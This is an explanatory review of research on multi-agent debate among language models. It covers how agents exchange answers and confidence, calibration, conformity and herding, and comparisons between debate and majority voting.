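# Confidence exchange and conformity among interacting language-model agents

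## What it means for language models to exchange answers and confidence

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to write replies to the text it receives. Its replies are partly random, so separate runs of the same model on the same question often give different answers. Developers use this variation by giving several runs the same question, letting each run read what the others wrote, and asking them all to answer again. In this literature, an agent is a running instance of a model that gives its own answer and can read the answers of others. Its peers are the other agents in the group, which may run on the same model or on models from different companies.

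Agents can share an answer alone, the reasons for it, or how confident they are in it. This exchange can lead an agent with a wrong answer to correct it after reading a better argument, but it can also lead an agent with the right answer to switch to a wrong one.

### One question, three agents

In the standard procedure, called multi-agent debate, agents answer separately, then read one another's responses and revise their own over one or more rounds. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) ran it mostly with three agents and two rounds, on OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo. The model and its scores are long outdated, but the steps are still worth knowing.

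One of their examples comes from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Six positive integers stand on the faces of a cube. Each corner carries the product of the three numbers on the faces that meet there, and the eight corner numbers add up to 1001. What do the six face numbers add up to: 18, 13, 1001 or 31? (It is 31. The corner total equals the product of the three sums of opposite faces, and 1001 is 7 × 11 × 13, so those sums must be 7, 11 and 13.)

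In the first round, each agent receives only the question and an instruction to explain its answer and finish with a letter. One agent chose 18, another chose 1001, and the third chose 31. The program then copies the two peers' responses, including their reasons, into each agent's next prompt and asks the agent to examine all three solutions and give an updated answer. No agent learns which peer is usually right. In the second round, all three answered 31.

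The group still has to give a single answer. In Du and colleagues' runs, the agents nearly always converged, so there was little disagreement left to settle. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) reports that most systems end with a majority vote, a judge or a consensus, and that almost all stop after a fixed number of rounds. On the cube question, all three agents gave 31 as their final answer, so a vote would select 31. The majority vote that matters for comparison takes the most frequent of several independent answers, with no exchange between agents. Here it would have produced a three-way tie and a one-in-three chance of picking the correct answer.

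The exchange did something here that counting could not, but the same work also includes debates that went wrong. In one, the agents had to work out how many people were at a concert, given that Courtney's report of 48 overstated the true number by 20%. One agent correctly answered 40, since 40 × 1.2 is 48. Its peer took 20% off 48 and got 38.4. In the next round, the agent that had been right criticised the peer's method but then changed its answer to 38.4. Abandoning a correct answer after reading a peer's wrong one is called capitulation.

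On 100 grade-school mathematics problems, Du and colleagues report 77% correct for a single agent, 81% for a majority vote and 85% for debate, each with an uncertainty of about four points. Debate's lead was larger on arithmetic, where the figures were 67%, 69% and 82%. A single agent that criticised and revised its own answer scored 72% on arithmetic and 75% on the grade-school problems. Debate gives every agent both a second attempt and a view of its peers' answers. Only a reflection control, in which agents revise as often as in debate but do not see anyone else's answer, can separate the two effects.

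The wording of the second prompt matters too. Du and colleagues found the agents rather "agreeable" and suspected that training on human preferences was the cause. With prompts that made them keep their own solutions longer, the agents agreed more slowly but reached better final answers.

### Three ways to obtain a model's confidence

This procedure does not require agents to report their confidence. Adding confidence reports requires a way to get a confidence value from the model. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) describes the available methods.

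The simplest way to get an agent's confidence is to ask for it. Stated confidence is a number or phrase that expresses how sure the agent is, such as "70%" or "I'm not certain". Because it is ordinary text, other agents can read it like any other part of a response.

A model writes in small pieces called tokens. Token probability is the probability it computes, before writing each token, for every possible next one. On the cube question, one can read how much probability the model gives to the letter for 31 and how much to the other three letters. When the answer is free text, one can instead show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and compare the probabilities of "true" and "false". A peer that reads only text cannot see these probabilities, so the program running the debate has to extract the value and add it to the text the peer reads.

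Sampled confidence is the share of repeated runs in which a model gives the same answer. If seven out of ten runs give the answer 31, the sampled confidence in 31 is 70%. Researchers can measure it without access to the model's internals, and they choose how many runs to make.

These values can differ widely for the same answer. Du and colleagues found that when the model was unsure of a fact, separate agents gave different answers, which means sampled confidence was low, yet each agent stated high confidence in its own answer when asked. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), uses a separate term, faithful calibration, for the match between the uncertainty a model expresses and its internal uncertainty. A model can express its internal uncertainty faithfully and still be wrong about the facts.

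### Calibration and discrimination

Whichever method supplies the number, it can be good or bad in two quite different respects. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy, so that answers given at 80% are right 80% of the time. Discrimination is how far confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones, whatever its general level. (Psychologists often call it metacognitive sensitivity. "Sensitivity" has another job below.)

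Take two agents, X and Y, that each answer ten questions and get six right.

| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the six right answers | 60% | 95% |
| Confidence on the four wrong answers | 60% | 90% |
| Average confidence | 60% | 93% |
| Share of answers right | 60% | 60% |
| Chance that a right answer carries more confidence than a wrong one | 0.5 (all ties) | 1.0 |

X is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every answer the same confidence, so its confidence can't be used to pick out errors. Y's confidence is 33 points too high on average, but its right answers all have 95% confidence and its wrong answers all have 90%, so anyone who knows this pattern can separate them perfectly.

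The usual measures follow these two ideas. Expected calibration error sorts answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. With Y's ten answers in a single bin from 90 to 100%, the error is 33 percentage points. The bottom row of the table is the area under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 is no better than chance. Steyvers and Peters show an AUC of 0.778 for GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice questions, with confidence higher than accuracy, as it is for many models.

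Discrimination seems more important than calibration for a group of agents, but it isn't enough. Suppose Y is grouped with another agent, Z, that gives 70% confidence on its right answers and 40% on its wrong ones. Y and Z each discriminate perfectly among their own answers, but a group that follows the higher number will follow Y every time, including when Y is wrong at 90% and Z is right at 70%. Comparing confidence across agents requires a common scale, and good calibration is one way to provide it.

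### The result with two people

The hope that sharing confidence might help comes in large part from an experiment on visual perception. In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) showed pairs of people two brief displays, each a ring of six striped patches. In one display, one patch had slightly higher contrast than the rest, and the task was to say which display contained it. Each person first chose alone. If the two disagreed, they talked until they agreed on a joint answer.

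A person's sensitivity, *s*, is the steepness of the curve that plots how often they pick the second display against the actual difference in contrast. The curve is steeper for people who can detect smaller differences. Bahrami and colleagues then compared four possibilities for what the members of a pair manage to tell each other, and what the pair's sensitivity should be in each case. The last two columns show the pair's predicted sensitivity when one person has a sensitivity of 1.0 and their partner has a sensitivity of 0.8 or 0.3.

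| What the pair does | Pair's sensitivity | 1.0 and 0.8 | 1.0 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares choices only, flips a coin on disagreement | (s₁ + s₂)/2 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Learns who is better and follows that person | the larger of s₁ and s₂ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shares confidence on each trial | (s₁ + s₂)/√2 | 1.27 | 0.92 |
| Shares each impression and its reliability separately | √(s₁² + s₂²) | 1.28 | 1.04 |

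The √2 in the confidence-sharing formula comes from the way independent noise adds. On each trial, each person gets a noisy impression of the contrast difference and reports their confidence as that impression divided by their own usual noise. The pair adds the two reports and goes with the sign of the total. Each report carries one unit of noise, and because the noise is independent, the total carries √2 units. The signals add in full, so the pair's sensitivity is the sum of the two individual sensitivities divided by √2.

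The pair beats its better member only when (s₁ + s₂)/√2 exceeds s₁, which requires s₂ to be more than √2 − 1, or about 0.41, of s₁. A partner at 0.8 of s₁ therefore improves the result, but a partner at 0.3 makes the pair do worse than the better person would alone, even though both report their confidence honestly. This happens because a confidence report doesn't show how noisy a person's impressions are, so the weaker partner's strong impressions count as much as the other's despite being mostly noise.

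Only this formula fitted the data. Fifteen pairs with similar eyesight did better than their better members. When the experimenters secretly added noise to one partner's display, the benefit disappeared, and most pairs with a ratio below 0.4 did worse than the better partner. Partners who could see each other's choices but not talk gained nothing, even though they were told the right answer after every trial, while those who talked gained even if they were never told.

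In *The role of metacognition in human social interactions*, Frith (2012) reports that each pair developed its own scale of phrases, from "saw it well" down to "didn't see anything". Pairs that settled on a small set of phrases sooner gained more from collaborating. When the experimenters supplied a non-verbal scale instead, unequal partners no longer lost by collaborating, but equal partners gained less than they did in free conversation.

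Two years later Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, found the gain without any conversation. He had 38 people do the same task alone, then paired them on paper, put their confidence ratings on a common scale, and took the more confident answer on each trial. These answers were correct 69.9% of the time, against 67.8% for the better member of each pair. But when the task used lines that most people misjudge, the more confident answer was correct only 17% of the time, against 25% for the better member. Koriat explains that confidence follows how popular an answer is, and popular answers are usually but not always correct. For example, when two people disagree about whether the capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney, the more confident one is more likely to be wrong.

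This limit applies almost unchanged to language models, because sampled confidence is the popularity of an answer across a model's runs. A model that gives the same wrong answer in most of its runs will have high sampled confidence in that answer.

The formula also assumes that the two people err independently. If they always made the same error, adding their reports would double the noise along with the signal, and the pair would do no better than the average of its members. Koriat has a case in between. Across two people, whose answers were almost uncorrelated, the more confident answers beat the less confident ones by 6.6 points on items that most people get right. Across two sessions of the same person, whose answers correlated at 0.63, the difference was 2.7 points. Two copies of one model may well be closer to the same person asked twice. And the threshold of 0.41 belongs to a two-choice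 visual task with a particular kind of noise; nobody has derived it for agents that answer exam questions. (Migdał, Raczaszek-Leonardi and colleagues (2011), in *Information-sharing and aggregation models for interacting minds*, extend the formula to groups of any size.)

People cite this result when discussing machines because of a broader claim about metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. Frith argues that explicit metacognition, the kind people can report to others, evolved because it improved joint decisions. *Imagining and building wise machines* (2024) suggests that machines with good metacognition would cooperate better.

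### Conformity, persuasion and herding

When an agent changes its answer after reading its peers' responses, the change alone doesn't show whether the cause was persuasion or conformity. Persuasion means the agent changed its answer because of the reasons a peer gave, good or bad, while conformity means it changed because its peers held a different answer, not because of their reasons.

Transcripts sometimes hint at whether an agent was persuaded by its peer's reasoning or merely copied its answer. In another debate printed by Du and colleagues, about a chest of gems, one agent first answered 225 and its peer gave the correct answer, 595. In the second round the agent adopted the peer's count of rubies but kept its own mistake about the emeralds, and answered 560. It reached 595 only in the third round. An agent that merely copied would have written 595 in the second round, so the peer's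 reasoning seems to have had some influence. In the concert debate, the agent faulted its peer's method but adopted its number anyway, a change that is hard to attribute to the peer's reasoning. Neither transcript settles the question, because the explanation a model writes for changing its answer may not be the actual cause. A cleaner test is to show the agent only its peers' answers, without their reasoning, and see whether it still switches.

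Conformity can be justified. Suppose an agent is right 60% of the time on questions with two options, and two peers, each right 70% of the time, both give the other answer. If the peers err independently, their answer is correct with probability 0.78, and the agent should switch. If they always err together, their answers count as only one, and the probability falls to 0.61. Deferring to a peer's higher confidence fits neither term neatly. A stated confidence of 95% gives no argument about the question itself, but it is evidence if the peer tends to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.

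Herding is a group process in which later choices follow earlier ones, so chance errors made early can spread. For example, 25 agents might answer a two-option question in turn, each with a 70% chance of being right if left alone. If each agent copies the leading option once it is ahead by two answers, most of the group ends up wrong about 16% of the time. If the same agents answered separately and voted, the majority would be wrong less than 2% of the time. Herding can produce these errors even when each agent's decision to copy is reasonable. Multi-agent debate prevents herding in the first round, when agents don't see each other's answers, but allows it from the second round on.

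### Three views of what the exchange does

Researchers who study these procedures have reached three different conclusions. One is that exchange adds little to a majority vote. On this view, the vote already captures most of the benefit of having several independent answers, and discussion moves about as many agents away from the correct answer as towards it.

Others think exchanging answers helps once agents also share confidence that is calibrated (it matches how often they are right) and discriminates (it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones). On this view, agents in the usual procedure are like the pairs that could see each other's choices but not discuss them, and sharing such confidence should help them as talking helped the other pairs.

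The remaining view is that exchange mainly produces agreement. Agents defer to their peers whether or not the peers are right, so the group expresses more confidence with every round while its accuracy stays the same or falls. On this view, better confidence scores could make things worse by giving agents another reason to conform.

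## The view that debate adds little to a majority vote

A group that debates and then votes has two possible advantages over a single agent. It has several answers to choose from, and its agents can read each other's work. Tillmann reports that researchers mostly credit the reading, through which agents share different perspectives and feedback. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, credit the vote. They prove that, for a simplified kind of agent, reading peers' answers does not change the average chance of being right. They also report experiments in which a vote on the agents' first answers did about as well as a debate, or better.

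### Agents that only count

The simplified agent keeps a count for each possible answer. Suppose it holds 2 for the right answer and 3 for the wrong one. Its belief in the right answer is the share of the total, 2/5 or 0.4, and that is also its chance of giving the right answer. (Formally, the agent first draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, which has the counts as its parameters, and then draws an answer using those probabilities. The chance of each answer still works out to its share of the counts.)

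Five identical agents now answer. Each reads all five answers, including its own, and adds one count for each. Each answer is right with probability 0.4, so on average the five answers add 2 counts to the right side and 3 to the wrong side. The expected counts are then 4 and 6, so the expected belief is 4/10, still 0.4.

The same thing happens with any starting counts. If the counts add up to *S* and the belief in the right answer is *p*, the right answer has a count of *pS*. Reading *n* answers adds *np* to that count on average, so the expected new belief is (*pS* + *np*)/(*S* + *n*), which equals *p*. The belief is therefore a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value is always its current value.

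The average hides a lot of movement in individual debates. Here are all the possible outcomes of the first exchange in the example:

| Right answers among the five | Chance | New counts (right, wrong) | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8% | 2, 8 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 25.9% | 3, 7 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 34.6% | 4, 6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 23.0% | 5, 5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 7.7% | 6, 4 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 1.0% | 7, 3 | 0.7 |

Belief in the right answer rises in about 32% of debates and falls in about 34%. Later rounds do not correct a fall on average, so a group whose belief has dropped to 0.2 has an expected belief of 0.2 in every later round.

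Voting, by contrast, amplifies whichever answer is most likely. If the agents start with 3 counts for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, each is right 60% of the time, a vote of five is right 68% of the time, and a vote of 25 is right 85% of the time. Choi and colleagues prove more generally that a large enough vote will almost certainly pick the right answer as long as it is the most likely one, even if its probability is well below a half. When a wrong answer is the most likely, voting makes the result worse. With two possible answers and each agent right 40% of the time, a vote of five is right only 32% of the time.

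The theorem is about each agent's belief, but a debate usually ends in a vote. In the same example, a vote of five agents that start at 0.6 is right 68.3% of the time if taken immediately and 66.7% of the time if taken after one round of reading. The exchange moves some groups above 0.6 and others below it, and the groups that fall lose more vote accuracy than the others gain. With agents that start at 0.4, the vote improves slightly, from 31.7% to 33.3%. So among agents that only count, debate moves the vote's accuracy slightly toward 50% in both cases.

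### What the theorem leaves open

The result holds only if the peers an agent reads are, on average, exactly as likely to be right as the agent itself. Identical agents that all read each other meet this condition. So does an agent that reads only its own previous answers, so a debate and a reflection control have the same expected accuracy in this model. The condition can fail when agents read only some of their peers. Choi and colleagues give the example of three agents in a line, where the middle agent reads both neighbours and the outer two read only the middle one. After one exchange, the three can hold different beliefs, and the middle agent's belief no longer matches the average of those it reads.

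Updating can be useful even when beliefs follow a martingale, and *Martingale Score* (2025) treats the property as a mark of rational updating. A doctor who puts the chance of an illness at 30% before a test should expect to put it at 30% afterwards, averaged over the possible results. A good test still helps, because it raises the figure for patients who are ill and lowers it for those who aren't. In the counting model, by contrast, belief in the right answer doesn't rise even on average, because the peers' answers are assumed to contain no information beyond what the agent's own counts already reflect. That assumption may be false of language models.

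Language models also read the reasons given for answers, which may be how Du and colleagues' agents got from a three-way tie to the right answer on the cube question. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds the effect of reasons to the model as a private critique, which shifts an agent's belief separately from the count of answers. If the critique favours the right answer on average, belief in that answer rises from round to round, and the paper describes training meant to bring this about. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that belief can also stop being a martingale when answers are weighted by confidence.

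The model also requires a fixed list of possible answers. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) points out that creative writing has no such list and a judge's quality score doesn't behave like a count. Choi and colleagues did test one open-ended task, summarizing 30 news articles. The best agent's word overlap with a reference summary rose from 0.269 after one round to 0.283 after three, compared with 0.276 for the best agent working alone.

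### Five small agents against a vote

The main experiments used five copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and, separately, five copies of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, both small models whose weights anyone can download. The seven tasks were arithmetic, grade-school mathematics, professional medicine, formal logic, sentence completion, commonsense questions, and choosing the more helpful and less harmful of two texts. The vote used only the five first answers. These are the average percentages correct across the seven tasks:

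| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0 | 62.0 |
| Debate, all read all, 2 rounds | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Debate, all read all, 5 rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |
| Debate, each reads some peers, 2 rounds | 73.3 | 69.9 |
| Debate through a central agent, 2 rounds | 65.5 | 60.9 |
| Vote on the first answers | 76.9 | 72.4 |

The vote scores higher than the debate in both columns, and it takes far less computation because each agent answers only once. But for Qwen, the lead comes entirely from the two mathematical tasks. On arithmetic, the vote scored 99% and the two-round debate 76%. On the other five tasks, the debate averaged 70.3% and the vote 69.1%, a difference too small to mean much with 126 to 300 questions per task. For Llama, the vote was also ahead on those five tasks, by 66.1% to 64.7%.

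Choi and colleagues also checked whether the average accuracy of individual agents stays level, as the theorem predicts. It does on most tasks from the first round of debate to the fifth, though Qwen's accuracy on formal logic fell from 49% to 40%. However, a single Qwen agent gets 81% on arithmetic and 87% on grade-school problems, while debating agents get only 54% and 77% in the first round. Individual accuracy therefore seems to have fallen sharply at the first exchange, which wouldn't happen if agents only counted answers. The cause may be the limit of 512 tokens per response, which leaves less room for the solution once an agent starts commenting on four others, but this is a guess.

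The results of a more direct check fit the theorem better. The authors took debates on formal logic at a given round, ran the next round five times from that point, and compared the average accuracy with the accuracy before it. The two differed by at most 2.3 points across both models and three rounds.

Whether debate beats a majority vote can depend on how a program extracts the final answer. On grade-school problems, Choi and colleagues told each Qwen agent to write its final answer in curly brackets in a fixed form, and the vote scored 94.0% and debate 88.7%. With the extraction method from Du and colleagues' work, the vote scored 67.0% and debate 75.3%. Some of debate's apparent improvement in reasoning may come from better formatting, because a second response gives the agent another chance to write its answer in a form the program recognises. This casts some doubt on the four-point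 lead for debate over voting that Du and colleagues reported on the same kind of problem.

Using larger models did not change the result much. With Qwen2.5-32B, the vote scored 94.3% on grade-school problems and a two-round debate scored 94.0%. With three GPT-4 agents, one round of debate scored within a percentage point of the vote on all four tasks tested (arithmetic, commonsense, sentence completion and choosing between two texts). However, scores of 99% on arithmetic left debate almost no room to improve on the vote, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

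Choi and colleagues then tried to steer debates towards right answers. When they kept every right answer fixed once an agent had given it, Qwen's average accuracy rose to about 83% after five rounds. This requires knowing the answers, but it shows how much accuracy debates lose when agents give up right answers. They also tested two methods that don't require knowing the answers. In one, agents kept an answer that matched the majority, and in the other, they adopted the majority answer 30% of the time. Both reached about 76% in two-round debates, three points above ordinary debate but just below the plain vote.

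### A task on which debate gained a great deal

Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, used puzzles in which an agent can check a peer's argument line by line. Each character is a knight, who always tells the truth, a knave, who always lies, or a spy, who may do either. For example, one puzzle has three characters, exactly one of whom is a spy. Violet says that the number of spies is odd, Uma says that Violet is lying, and Xavier says that exactly one of Violet and himself is a knave. Violet is telling the truth, so Uma is lying. Xavier can't be a knave, because his statement would then be true, and he can't be a knight, because it would then be false. So Xavier is the spy, Uma is the knave and Violet is the knight.

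Three agents first propose a complete solution. They then discuss the characters one at a time. For each character, every agent says which peers it agrees with and why, then writes its full solution again. At the end, each agent gives a final solution and the program takes a majority vote on each character's role. A supervisor such as GPT-5 breaks ties. The default team mixes a strong, a medium and a weak model: gpt-5-nano, qwen-turbo and gemini-2.5-flash-lite.

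The gains are much larger than any in Choi and colleagues' experiments. The first four rows below give the percentage of puzzles solved completely. The last two give the number of language-model calls the procedure needs with three agents and one pass through the characters, excluding the supervisor.

| | 4 characters | 6 characters | 8 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote before debate | 17.3 | 6.0 | 3.3 |
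| Vote after debate | 69.3 | 46.7 | 36.0 |
| Average agent before debate | 35.3 | 27.1 | 22.7 |
| Average agent after debate | 77.1 | 55.6 | 44.9 |
| Calls, vote only | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Calls, with debate | 30 | 42 | 54 |

The starting vote is a weak baseline, since it does worse than the average agent. Two weak agents can outvote a strong one, and three agents can name three different roles for a character, leaving no majority. On four-character puzzles, the best agent in each team must have solved at least 35% on average, because the best agent can't score below its team's average. Using that agent's answers would therefore have at least doubled the vote's score. The supervisor may also have contributed to the final figures.

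The rise in the average agent's score is harder to dismiss, because it reflects better solutions from individual agents, without a vote or supervisor. But the agents may not have needed their peers to improve, since each also rewrote its solution at least five times. A reflection control, in which agents revise alone, would have separated the effect of peers from the effect of rewriting.

Wu and colleagues ran a regression on 745 debates and found that the strongest predictor of a good final result was the share of roles right at the start. Teams that began 10 points higher ended about 6 points higher, other things equal. Debates that began without a clear majority ended about 8.5 points higher than the rest, which suggests that early disagreement is useful to the agents. Three copies of gpt-5-nano did better than three copies of gpt-4.1-mini at every difficulty, and the best mixed team was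 the one made up of strong models. Mixing strong models brought a modest gain over using copies of one, but teams of weak agents did poorly whatever the procedure. They conclude that a team's strongest member limits how well it can do.

Showing agents each other's confidence ratings, on a scale from 1 to 10, was associated with a gain of 2.3 points that was not statistically significant. The standard error was 1.7 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about one point to a gain of more than five. The ratings were the models' own and were not adjusted, so the result applies to raw stated confidence, not calibrated confidence.

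The debates offer some evidence that agents do more than count votes. When most of the team was wrong about a character, gemini-2.5-flash still ended up right 34% of the time and gpt-5-mini 30%, compared with under 4% for gemini-2.5-flash-lite in the default team. Wu and colleagues also report that agents who followed sound arguments were right over 90% of the time. However, the language model that rated the arguments could see the correct solution, and could easily have rated an argument as sound because it led to the right role.

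### The same number of answers on both sides

These figures don't show whether debate would beat a vote with the same resources. A fair comparison for the debate on four-character puzzles would be a vote over about 30 independent solutions, but Wu and colleagues report only the vote over three. If an agent solves a puzzle in a third of its runs and its wrong answers are all different, a vote over 30 runs would nearly always pick the correct answer. If it makes the same mistake in most of its runs, adding runs would only make the vote more likely to pick that mistake, and a peer's argument might be the only way to correct it.

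Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, ran the equal-budget comparison on other tasks. They used 23 open models with between 0.6 and 109 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Three copies of a model debated for three rounds, which makes nine responses, against a vote over nine independent answers from the same model. These are the average percentages correct:

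| | One agent | Debate | Vote over nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| MMLU exam questions | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| Commonsense questions | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |

Only the difference on commonsense questions is statistically significant, and it favours the vote. The debate also processed 3.4 times as many tokens, because agents reread their peers' responses every round. Mixed teams, which did well in Wu and colleagues' puzzles, did no better here. Across 80 teams of three different models, debate scored 88.4% and a nine-answer vote from the same models scored 89.4%. Some teams of weaker models beat their best member by ten points or more after debating, but votes from the same models did slightly better.

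These results support the practical half of the view but contradict the theory behind it. Agents corrected a wrong answer in 7.6% of cases and gave up a right one in 4.0%, so debate raised individual accuracy, almost entirely in the first exchange. Part of this gain doesn't require agents to judge each other's reasons. If five agents are each right 60% of the time and all adopt the majority answer, each is then right 68% of the time, the same as a vote. But mixed teams also overturned 64% of the wrong majorities they started with, which agents that merely follow the majority would never do. A vote over nine answers can achieve the same gain in a different way, when six further answers outvote a bad first three.

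Technical faults distorted this comparison too. In long debates, the transcript could fill the model's context window, so the agent returned nothing and the program marked it wrong. In one set of comparisons, debate trailed the vote by 1.8 points before Ferreira and colleagues fixed this, and the gap was 0.06 points afterwards. On their hardest questions, a different limit had lowered the vote's score, and removing it erased an apparent lead for debate.

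Other comparisons give more mixed results. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports debate slightly ahead of voting on average, with many wins and losses that cancel out. Qian's *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) cites work by Wunderlich and colleagues in which debate wins at some budgets and voting wins at others.

Ferreira and colleagues limit their conclusions to small open models, and one of their results suggests that size could matter. When they gave different personas to copies of Llama-4-Scout, the largest model they tested, the debating group beat the matched vote by 87% to 83% on MMLU. They call this result anecdotal. Debate may add less for models that reason at length before answering, since these models seldom change their answers. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), a reasoning version of Qwen3-8B changed its answer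 2% to 6% of the time, against 42% to 90% for other models of about that size. Qian found similar stability in committees that included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, where 92% to 97% of final choices matched the initial ones. Those were opinion questions with no right answer, so an agent had less reason to give way than it would after a peer exposed a mistake in its arithmetic. But where answers change this little, a vote after the debate counts nearly the same answers as a vote before it.

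## The view that sharing calibrated confidence makes debate work

In the counting model, a peer's answer adds one count whether the peer worked it out or guessed. By contrast, the pairs of people in Bahrami and colleagues' experiment gained from talking because each person could say how sure they were. Some researchers conclude that debate among language models fails to beat a vote because the agents lack this information, or have it in a form they can't use. They have built systems in which each agent sends a confidence value along with its answer. The systems differ in where that value comes from and how the receiving agent uses it, and both differences matter.

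### Two early systems

*ReConcile* (Chen, Saha and Bansal, 2023) puts ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude 2 into one discussion. Each model answers, explains its answer and states a confidence between 0 and 1. In up to three later rounds, the program groups the responses by answer and shows each model how many peers chose each one, with their explanations and confidence. The prompt also includes a few human explanations that had led a peer to correct a mistake, as examples of what convinces that peer. A vote weighted by confidence decides the final answer.

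Since models state high confidence most of the time, the program doesn't use their numbers directly. It replaces them with fixed weights that spread the top of the scale apart:

| Stated confidence | Weight in the vote |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 to just under 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 to just under 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Above 0.6 and below 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 or lower | 0.1 |

Suppose one agent answers "yes" with confidence 0.95 and two answer "no" with confidence 0.7 each. Adding the raw confidences gives "no" the win by 1.4 to 0.95, but "yes" wins by 0.8 to 0.6 if the confidences are first converted to weights of 0.8 for the "yes" agent and 0.3 for each "no" agent.

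On 100 questions from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, the full system scored 79.0%. Without confidence values it scored 77.7%, a difference within the margin of error. With three copies of ChatGPT in place of three different models, it scored 72.2%. So using different models seems to have raised accuracy far more than the confidence values did. Taking the most confident agent's answer gave 74.7%, worse than an unweighted vote at 77.1%.

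*DebUnc* (Yoffe, Amayuelas and Wang, 2024) instead took confidence from token probabilities. Its main measure is the average entropy of a response, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it puts most of it on one. Three copies of Mistral-7B, a small open model, debated for three rounds.

The program passed the confidence on in one of two ways. It could write a number from 1 to 10 into the prompt beside each response. Or it could change the receiving model's attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token influences the next one, so that responses from confident peers had more influence. The experiment also included an "oracle" that knows the correct answers and gives full confidence to right responses and almost none to wrong ones. No real system could have this, but it shows what agents would do with perfect information.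 These are the average percentages correct over five tests:

| How agents learn of each other's confidence | Confidence from entropy | Confidence from the oracle |
|---|---|---|
| They don't | 53 | 53 |
| A number in the prompt | 54 | 57 |
| Changed attention | 55 | 67 |

Entropy was a weak signal. A right response had lower entropy than a wrong one only 63% of the time, where chance is 50%. Agents also seemed to make little use of confidence scores in the prompt. In the oracle column, where they saw a 10 beside every right answer and a 1 beside every wrong one, they gained only four points. The attention method gained fourteen, but with the oracle it nearly hides the wrong responses whenever a right one is available, so the agents had little to weigh. Yoffe and colleagues also found that agents gained more from sharing confidence when the measure better distinguished right responses from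 wrong ones, but this gain grew much more slowly when the confidence was only a number in the prompt.

### Putting two models on one scale

Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, studied pairs of different models. They began with a failure of ordinary debate. When only one of GPT-4o-mini and Microsoft's Phi-4 was right at the start, fewer than half of the debates ended with both on the right answer. Their system adds a confidence score to every response, in four steps:

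1. Both agents answer separately and explain their answers.
2. The program obtains a raw confidence for each answer. Either it asks the agent for a number from 0 to 100, or it calculates one from the probabilities of the tokens that make up the answer. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, their product is 0.432. The program takes the cube root, 0.76, so that long answers don't look less certain just for being long.
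3. It corrects the score with a formula fitted beforehand, then writes the corrected score next to the answer.
4. The agents take turns for two more rounds. Each reads the whole debate so far and responds, and the program scores the new response in the same way. If they still disagree at the end, the answer with the higher confidence wins.

The correction in step 3 is usually Platt scaling. Lin and Hooi set aside between 200 and 1,000 questions from each benchmark and recorded the raw confidence *s* of each answer and whether the answer was right. They then fitted A and B in the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e^−(A*s* + B)), which turns *s* into a probability of being right. If a model is right only 60% of the time when it reports 95%, the curve should turn 95% into something near 60%.

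As long as this curve slopes upwards, it keeps a model's answers in the same order of confidence, so it can't improve the model's discrimination. But it can change how two models' confidence compares, which was the problem with agents Y and Z in the earlier example. A separate curve for each agent would greatly lower Y's 90% on wrong answers and raise Z's 70% on right answers.

Calibration had a large effect on BIGGSM, a set of long arithmetic word problems. When GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4 disagreed and one was right, the right one had the higher raw token probability in 22 of 98 cases. With Platt scaling, it had the higher score in 84 of 103, and the pair's accuracy rose from 69.4% to 74.7%. But Phi-4 alone scored 76.0% and GPT-4o-mini 62.8%, so a pair that always followed Phi-4 would have scored slightly higher than the debate. Platt scaling fits a curve to each model on the same kind of problem,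 so it also captures which model is usually better at it. Some of what looks like confidence in a particular answer may just reflect the better model's higher accuracy on these problems.

Elsewhere the debates scored higher than the better model in the pair. The averages below are calculated from Lin and Hooi's published scores on four benchmarks for two pairs of models: GPT-4o-mini with Phi-4, and GPT-4o-mini with Llama-3.1-70B.

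| | Average % correct |
|---|---|
| The better model on each benchmark, alone | 72.0 |
| Debate without confidence | 72.7 |
| Debate with raw token probabilities | 74.4 |
| Debate with Platt-scaled token probabilities | 76.0 |
| Debate with raw stated confidence | 75.1 |
| Debate with Platt-scaled stated confidence | 76.3 |

Sharing raw confidence added about two points, and correcting it added another one or two. These gains are larger than in Wu and colleagues' puzzle debates, where visible but uncorrected confidence ratings made no clear difference.

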